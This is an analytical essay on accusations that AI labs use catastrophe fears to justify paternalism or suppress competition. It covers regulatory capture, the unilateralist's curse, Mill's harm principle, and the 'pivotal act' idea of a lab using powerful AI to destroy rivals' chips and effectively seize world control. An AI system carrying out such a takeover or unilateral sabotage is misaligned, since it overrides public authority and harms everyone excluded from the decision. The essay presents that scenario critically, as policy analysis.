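# Does Fear of AI Catastrophe Lead AI Labs to Paternalism or to Suppressing Competition?

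## What exactly are safety-minded AI labs accused of?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and in May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction from AI is an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered.

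All three companies have kept building more capable models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, says powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better to have careful developers at the front. Many people find this hard to accept. Some think the fear is a sales pitch. Others think it is sincere but worry that it may lead a company to keep its best models to itself, for example, or press for rules that its competitors can't meet. The critics include investors and rival companies with money at stake, but also people who share the fear and want stricter rules.

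### The exchange of August 2026

Most of these complaints came up within a few days in August 2026, around an episode of *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, co-hosts. Gavin Baker, who manages investments at Atreides Management, said on the episode that "multiple people I trust" had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted his firm could one day be "the only private company in the world". Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone decide who may use very powerful AI.

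Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense" and that Sholto Douglas, an employee, called it "completely false". Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself never directly addressed the claim. The remark is weak evidence because it is hearsay and Baker has partly withdrawn it.

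Sacks's own accusation doesn't depend on it. He accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules or regulators to serve an industry or its leading firms at the public's expense. For example, practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told salons and mall kiosks to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold for less than dentists charged. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no immunity from antitrust law. In Sacks's account, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which drives out start-ups and open-source developers.

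Economists have a narrower name for that mechanism, "raising rivals' costs", which means gaining an advantage by making it more expensive for competitors to operate. Suppose a city requires every restaurant to write a detailed hygiene manual. A chain with two hundred branches writes it once and spreads the cost across them, while a café bears the whole cost for one kitchen. A chain that lobbies for the manual for this reason is raising its rivals' costs, even if the regulator is honest and the food becomes safer. The accusation is hard to settle partly because a rule can protect both the public and the market leader.

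In a reply on X on 15 August, Amodei rejected the "false choice" between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely, and said that the outcome depends on what the regulation contains. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. He cited California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law that Anthropic supported, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, though the law does leave some lighter duties on smaller developers of the very largest models. He also mentioned federal testing that would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others, and a possible slowdown that would hold back only the very best models while challengers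 caught up.

This answer is convincing for small start-ups but less so for a well-funded company just behind the leaders, which could expect to cross any such threshold soon. It also does not fully cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Amodei supports testing these too as they approach the frontier, but the White House had reportedly told AI companies earlier that month that its planned tests would exempt open-weight models.

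Sacks was not persuaded and warned of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. Kahn, who edits AI coverage at *Fortune*, sided mostly with Amodei. He observed that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Kahn granted that big chains can comply more easily and have more lobbying power. His restaurant comparison seems too favourable to the labs, though, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. The car industry, his other example, is a closer match. It has safety rules and is fairly concentrated, though Kahn thinks regulation is not the main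 cause of that concentration.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The suspicion is an old one. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, drawing on his time in US regulatory agencies, described an odd coalition behind laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had an incentive to support them quietly. The two groups could help pass the same laws without meeting or lying.

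Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the theory of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would make more money if government protected a cartel of approved AI suppliers from start-ups and open-source competition. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. He pointed to banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left the biggest ones bigger. Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in AI start-ups, and his own theory implies that readers should discount his view for that reason.

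Yandle's story also needs some adjustment to fit a company like Anthropic. He described two separate groups that wanted the same law for different reasons. A lab whose founders fear extinction and whose investors might profit from strict rules contains both groups, and sometimes the same person belongs to both. Even the people involved may then be unable to tell whether they support strict rules out of belief or for profit.

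The same dispute became personal in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay based on a speech. He wrote that signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems (roughly, a model's ability to register what it is and what circumstances it is in) are symptoms of something nobody can fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". He described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, a phrase Lee (2025) highlighted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. 404 Media quoted his comparison of AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and his advice that AI companies be open about what they are building and listen to people's worries.

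Sacks, then still at the White House, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

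### Motive, licence and effect

Sacks's wording has shifted. Accusing someone of fear-mongering suggests that the fear is insincere. But by August 2026 Sacks was writing that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". Here he treats Amodei's belief as sincere and objects to where it leads.

Critics often run three claims together here:

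- **Motive:** the fear is a pretence that serves the company's business.
- **Licence:** the fear is sincere, and it makes extreme conduct seem justified to the people who hold it.
- **Effect:** whatever anyone believes, the conduct concentrates power.

The motive and licence claims conflict, because someone who only pretends to fear extinction can't also be acting out of that fear. The effect claim is compatible with either, and with a lab that has entirely good intentions.

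The evidence for the motive claim is mostly about what the labs stand to gain. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Its revenue has grown fast, from an annual pace of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by August 2026, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. These interests give Anthropic a reason to exaggerate the risks of AI, but they don't show whether it does.

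Better evidence of whether lab leaders' fear is sincere would come from what they said before they had money at stake, and from what they say in private. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a 2017 email that later came out in litigation, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Elon Musk that they shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can). They added that a structure giving Musk control would be dangerous for the same reason. That they wrote this privately to each other suggests they weren't staging the fear for regulators.

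Conduct is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Anthropic for watering down bills and pursuing federal transparency legislation when, if Amodei is right about the danger, much stronger rules are needed soon. It also notes that he warns of takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but judges that a leaked Anthropic draft bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. These criticisms count against Anthropic, but they fit poorly with the accusation of regulatory capture, because Sacks accuses the company of whipping up fear to get strict rules and these critics accuse it of asking for rules that are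 too weak. An ordinary company that is worried about AI and also wants to avoid expensive obligations might well behave in the way both describe.

Baker's complaint in the same podcast also makes it harder to see the warnings as marketing. He said Amodei's gloom had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres. Amodei denied being the cause. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, and said that honesty about risk was right on the merits and probably no worse for credibility than silence. If Baker is right about the damage, the warnings are hurting the industry. They could still help a leading company by hurting its rivals more, but someone would have to show that, and Anthropic's success isn't enough evidence. Outright pretence looks like the weakest of the three claims.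 Mixed motives seem likely, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much each motive matters.

The weaker the pretence theory is, the stronger the licence claim becomes. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, made a version of the licence claim in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026. He called it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He also objected to the idea that a small set of experts should decide what is best for humanity. This second objection is a charge of paternalism, which means limiting people's choices for their own good and without their consent. A law that makes adult drivers wear seat belts is paternalistic in this sense, but a speed limit mostly isn't, because it protects other people on the road. Similarly, a lab that refuses to help someone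 build a pathogen is protecting third parties, while a lab that keeps a useful tool from adults because they might rely on it too much is being paternalistic.

To support the licence claim, a critic needs cases in which a lab did something that would normally be hard to defend and gave catastrophe as its reason. The critic also needs to know whether the restriction covered only dangerous uses or also reached harmless ones and inconvenient competitors, whether the lab accepted the same limit on itself, and whether anyone outside could overrule it. The 2017 email is suggestive because its writers treated the possibility that someone else would control AI as a reason to care very much about who controlled theirs. But the same thought led them to resist giving one man control, so the fear can also lead people to support checks on power.

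Some critics make arguments that don't require anyone to be lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and he was willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objected that Amodei's company is winning the race and that an industry should not police itself. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

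The effect claim should be judged on evidence about markets and institutions: how many companies can compete at the frontier, how much a given rule costs a small firm compared with a large one, and who can remove the people in charge. Amodei concedes some of the claim. In February 2026 he said on an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was gathering in AI companies, "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In his August post he said that AI structurally tends to concentrate power. He attributed this to scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computation and data, giving a lasting advantage to whoever can pay for the most computation. He thinks open-weight models only partly help, because running them at scale also takes chips.

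In August 2025, Sacks described the market as "Goldilocks", with five major American companies "vigorously competing" on frontier models, though he said this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Two months later, he blamed Anthropic for harm to start-ups. These statements could both be true, since five large companies may compete fiercely while small firms struggle, so whether competition is being suppressed depends heavily on which market one means.

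The timing also supports Amodei's view, because the leading labs grew to their present size under very little AI-specific federal law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Kahn considers this still true at the federal level. So safety rules can hardly explain most of the concentration so far. But if AI concentrates power even without such rules, a future rule that adds even modestly to the leaders' advantage could do more harm than it would in a market that anyone can enter.

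### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A separate complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up future dangers, which makes current ones look small and lets the companies portray themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

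He cites a sequence of events as evidence. Earlier policy papers, including a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document, did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed kept to it. By that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

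The order of events is suggestive, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also gave officials a new reason to think about more capable systems. The chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the moratorium letter, so they were not the ones who broke the promise. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. When the Commission later proposed delaying some of them, it mainly cited competitiveness and simpler administration. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw the power of the story and used it.

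Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. For public opinion, at least, the distraction charge looks wrong. Legislators are a different matter because they have limited time and staff, and while they work on extinction they can't work on biased hiring software. Still, a duty to report serious incidents or to let outsiders examine a model can expose discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones, if it is written to cover both.

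## Does fear of catastrophe justify coercion, secrecy or exclusion?

According to the licence claim, people who sincerely fear extinction will feel entitled to do things they would otherwise think wrong. Whether they would be right depends on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would be an immense loss, because it could kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations.
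2. If everyone is free to build powerful AI, someone will eventually cause such a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose.
3. Restricting those people makes the catastrophe less likely.
4. So it is right to restrict them.

The argument from stakes uses the fear of catastrophe to justify a restriction. The restriction might be coercion, such as seizing someone's computers; secrecy about a discovery; or exclusion, such as refusing to sell a rival the chips or models it needs.

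The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. The premises leave open how much safer the restriction would make anyone, what harm it would do, and who should impose it. A doctor may be right that confining a patient with a deadly infection would save lives, but in most countries she can't confine him on her own authority. A health officer or a court has to order the quarantine, and the patient can challenge the order.

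### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the argument its most careful form in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back, and he thinks it has been lucky not to draw a black one so far.

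Bostrom's example of luck is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he couldn't have explained why without spreading the secret. If governments had banned physics research, the unemployed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Secrecy would have delayed the spread of the discovery briefly at most. After a few cities had been destroyed, the survivors would probably have accepted police raids, paid informers and constant surveillance.

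Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

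He considers several milder remedies, such as steering research towards protective technologies or restricting dangerous materials, and finds that each covers only some cases. Halving the number of people who want to destroy everything might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because for some technologies one such person would be enough. That leaves two general remedies. One is policing good enough to stop almost any attempt at mass destruction before it happens. The other is global governance strong enough to stop states from racing or fighting with such technologies.

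Bostrom acknowledges that this policing could involve a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. But it would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so waiting for proof of the danger may mean acting too late. People who worry about AI often make the same point about timing.

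In the paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says he has only a *pro tanto* reason to favor more surveillance and global governance, which means a real reason that others could outweigh. He deliberately says little about those other reasons. The policing he has in mind is aimed at acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, such as blowing up a city. Training a competing chatbot isn't such an act, so a lab that wanted to use his argument against its competitors would have to show that their ordinary business is comparably dangerous.

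A more modest proposal in the same paper is closer to what AI companies do. A small number of providers could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. An AI company does something similar when it runs a model on its own servers and watches for misuse rather than publishing the weights. But in Bostrom's proposal, someone closely monitors the providers too.

### Pivotal acts

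Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, reached a more drastic conclusion. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the leading developers can't prevent catastrophe by holding back, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He reckoned that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if the leader's system is safe, he argued, someone else's will kill everyone unless the leader uses its own to prevent that. Yudkowsky called such a step a "pivotal act", and his usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips AI runs on.

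He added that he didn't advocate burning them. He used the example to show how powerful an AI the job would need, and he thought any act weak enough to be safe would be too weak to work. His original 2015 definition of "pivotal act" was also stricter than the way many people now use the phrase. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes it as covering actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and criticizes people for stretching it to mean delaying AGI for a few years.

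In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he disagreed that the first lab with a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that long before that point, the lab would probably have surprising capabilities it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

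Critch also thought the plan would do harm even if nobody carried it out. The lab would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and as it grew they would find it hard to trust one another. Departing staff would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors would fear for their own safety and race harder. He was happy for humanity to develop emergency ways of disabling runaway AI hardware, but he didn't want AI labs to plan them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that spreading the work across many institutions would be safer than having one lab do everything. He noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy.

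Defenders replied that Critch was counting on governments that wouldn't act. In the *Pivotal Act Intentions* discussion on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky said that a shared off-switch sounded "obviously impossible in real life". John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He argued that such a ban should be easier than restricting AI, since everyone knows what a plague is and the research is much less profitable. About a year later he conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work than he had expected.

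I find another comment in the same thread more damaging to the idea.

It asked what the lab would do the day after melting the chips. Every government would treat the lab as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their factories, so the lab would have to defeat their armies or take over their governments. A lab that succeeded would in effect become the world government, without the treaties or constitution people usually imagine one having.

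Yudkowsky now publicly proposes a treaty. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) calls for states to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He admits this is force, but says people can foresee lawful force and avoid it. He also argues that unlawful violence wouldn't work, because if someone ruined one AI company, others would buy its chips, and shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay the disaster.

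This is a good argument against attacking a company today, but a weaker one against a pivotal act, which assumes the lab has a system powerful enough to stop everyone at once. Ruling out a pivotal act requires an objection that still holds when the act would succeed.

### When would exclusion pay?

The argument from stakes counts the danger that a restriction prevents and leaves out the dangers that it creates. A fairer test is that excluding others pays only if

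*a* × *C* > *r* × *T* + *B*

Here *a* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe and *C* is the loss if catastrophe happens. On the other side, *r* is the rise in the probability of entrenched rule, in which a company or government gains power that nobody can later remove, and *T* is the loss if that happens. *B* is the benefits people forgo, such as cheaper software or medical research that an excluded company would have produced.

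Suppose a lab is thinking of shutting its rivals out of some essential technology. In the invented numbers below, the loss from catastrophe is 100 units and the loss from entrenched rule is 80. The second column corrects two errors in the lab's favour, each of 0.3 percentage points.

| | Lab's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in catastrophe risk | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Value of that fall | 2.00 | 1.70 |
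| Rise in risk of entrenched rule | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |
| Cost of that rise | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Benefits forgone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balance | +0.50 | −0.04 |

Exclusion is clearly worthwhile on the lab's figures but does slightly more harm than good on the corrected ones. Nobody can estimate these risks to within three-tenths of a point. The errors are also likely to favor exclusion, since the lab would profit from it and its leaders presumably think they can be trusted with power. Even the sign of *a* is open to dispute, because shutting out rivals could make accidents more or less likely.

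Counting future people in the catastrophe doesn't settle the matter, because permanent tyranny would harm them too. If *C* includes everyone who might ever live, it could be billions of times larger than *B*, and the forgone benefits would stop mattering. But *T* would grow along with *C*. If *T* stays at 80 percent of *C*, the test becomes whether exclusion cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.8 percentage points for every point it adds to the risk of entrenched rule, and raising the stakes further doesn't change that ratio.

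Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made the case for taking *T* seriously in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In an extract he published on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived or softened after a leader died. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin. Caplan thought succession was the hard part for such regimes. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind, and those ideas can weaken their commitment to the system.

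A world government would have no outside competitors, so it could keep its future leaders away from such ideas. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem. AI might do that if it could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. In a second extract, on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat".

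Lasting tyranny of that kind would itself be an existential risk, even if humanity survived it. Caplan's 5 percent is a guess, as he more or less admits. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a highly simplified estimate of below 1 percent and says it is very uncertain. But *r* is the extra risk from one particular act, which neither number estimates. A company that refuses to sell its best model to a competitor probably adds very little risk, while disabling every other AI project in the world would add a great deal.

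Bostrom agrees that a world government captured by a bad ideology could mean "game over for political progress". But he replies that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it kept frightened people from building a worse one in a crisis. That could be true, but it depends on the system continuing to be run carefully, and the crisis might never come.

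Some people distrust the formula when *a* is tiny and *C* is enormous, because their product can seem to justify almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

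The quantity *a* is only the change that a particular act makes to the total risk of catastrophe. People who fear AI often reply that the probabilities they have in mind aren't tiny, and some put the total risk at 10 percent or more. Even then, a lab that denies one start-up access to its model may change the total by almost nothing.

Even a small risk of catastrophe can be worth spending money to remove. In an example on Econlib, Caplan calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people is worth $70 billion. That is a good reason to pay for research but a weaker reason to close somebody's business, because the owner suffers a certain loss in return for a very small chance of helping everyone.

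### The unilateralist's curse

A lab could apply the formula honestly and still be part of a group that acts too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each act alone to take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but they judge the step separately. The decision therefore falls to whoever is most optimistic about the step, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

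Suppose five labs could each take some drastic action that would be a mistake, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it warranted. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one acts, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. With ten labs, the chance rises to 65 percent.

The labs' judgements wouldn't be fully independent, since their staff read the same papers and often move between companies. Shared errors would bring the figure down from 41 percent towards 10 percent. They would also make agreement among the labs less reassuring, because five labs prone to the same mistakes provide little more evidence than one.

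One remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence than it would if no one else could take the step. If only one actor wants to go ahead, that is a reason for it to think it has made a mistake. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) calculate how much stronger the evidence should be in a simple model where both the true value of a step and the errors in judging it follow a bell curve. A single actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the step's value to be above zero. With two actors, each should wait until its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

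A simpler remedy is to let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even a rule giving the decision to the tallest member of the group would remove the bias towards acting, though they don't recommend it. They prefer deferring to laws and other institutions that already prevent people from acting alone. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A lab that followed it could still believe, and say publicly, that a competitor was about to destroy the world, while leaving the decision to stop that competitor to a government.

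The curse also applies to openness. In the late 1970s staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published their findings, because they thought secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. As far as anyone knew, all four governments that had the secret had chosen to keep it. Similarly, if four labs decide that a model is too dangerous to release and a fifth publishes its weights, the fifth lab has decided for everyone. So the curse can support a law against releasing some models as well as a law against sabotaging them.

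*The Progressive* may have been right, as many people who defied their societies were. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record doesn't support discouraging people from acting alone, and points out that the 2016 paper concedes this. This is a serious objection to conformity in general, but it has less force when the acts are drastic and nobody can undo them. Other people can answer a dissenter's bad argument, but nobody could easily replace the world's chips after they were destroyed or remove a company that had taken control.

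### Harm and consent

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. This harm principle counts against paternalism, but it doesn't rule out coercing a developer whose model could help start a pandemic. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make their own rules. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it calls for a treaty.

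Mill did not think that preventing harm to others justified every restriction, though. He discussed the sale of poisons, which a few people buy for murder and many more buy for useful purposes. He would have let the law make sellers label the bottle and record the buyer's name and stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible for honest buyers to get. He also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them. For AI, his reasoning favours identity checks and records over a general ban wherever they would reduce the danger enough, but they might not do so for a model whose first serious misuse could kill millions.

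Mill was also writing about what society may do, not what a single lab may do. A farmer in Kenya never agreed to let a company in San Francisco decide who else may build AI, but she also never agreed to let that company or its competitors risk her life by building it. A lab that says AI is too dangerous for others to build freely has to explain why she should accept the risk from its own models, since the second premise applies to that lab too.

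In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp question the legitimacy of the dominant approach to studying existential risk, which they call techno-utopian. They argue that it doesn't represent the values of most people, and that it is undemocratic because it fits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk. If a small group defines catastrophe as the loss of the future it wants, such as one with settlements across the galaxy, other people have no obvious reason to make sacrifices for that future.

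But most people want to avoid being killed, and a government can act on that without any view about the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that democracies can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. As a rough illustration, a policy that cuts the chance of a catastrophe killing all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. A government using this method also has to count the policy's costs and consider who bears them.

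### What a lab may decide alone

A lab that fears catastrophe can limit itself without anyone's permission. It can delay its next model, spend more on security, refuse to help with weapons, and leave dangerous instructions out of its publications. It can also warn the public and argue openly for laws that would bind it. Some of these choices may still be paternalistic, or may break contracts or competition law, and fear of extinction doesn't exempt the lab from either. Withholding instructions for a pathogen protects the public, but that doesn't justify hiding evidence of danger from regulators, who need it to do their jobs.

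Forcing other people to stop, whether by searching data centres, confiscating chips, monitoring researchers or banning a class of models, requires public authority, with published rules and courts that can overrule the decision. So does exclusion that goes beyond a company's ordinary freedom to choose its customers, such as an agreement among the leading labs to deny newcomers something they need. A lab's fear of catastrophe, however sincere, does not entitle it to sabotage a competitor.

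The law does make exceptions in emergencies. In December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop it. The owners sued, partly over belongings they hadn't had time to remove. In 1853 the California Supreme Court ruled against them because the danger was immediate and the house would have burned anyway. A lab might be in a comparable position if a rival's system were already out of control and no official could respond in time. Even then, it should do as little damage as possible and answer for it in court afterwards. A forecast that a competitor's model may become dangerous in two years is not a comparable emergency, because the lab has time to go to a legislature.

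Defenders of pivotal acts would say that the legislature won't listen, and they may be right. A lab acting alone might then prevent more harm than it otherwise would. But a government too weak or slow to restrain dangerous developers would probably also be unable to restrain the lab afterwards, so *r* rises along with *a*. Public authority doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Caplan mainly feared governments, and a legislature that excludes small developers, relying on a leading lab's claims, may write that lab's errors into law.

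## Are a few careful developers safer than many competitors?

A company that fears AI could stay out of the business. In Claude's Constitution, a document about how it wants its model Claude to behave, Anthropic explains why it hasn't. In a passage that Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that it shouldn't leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

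Anthropic's bet is that other people will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, that how dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how, and that a careful company at the front can set standards that others copy.

The first claim is easy to believe in 2026, with several American and Chinese companies at or near the frontier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But when powerful AI arrives matters for safety too. If one more strong competitor brings it forward by a year, everyone working on safety loses that year, including the staff of the careful lab. Anthropic's success is also part of why the field is so crowded.

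On the second claim, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices affect the chance of an AI disaster, which is not fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice." Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether a model escapes control depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong.

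This seems right for misuse but less certain for loss of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. If they are easy, a careless lab would probably solve them too, so having a careful developer helps most when the difficulty is somewhere in between.

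### The race to the top

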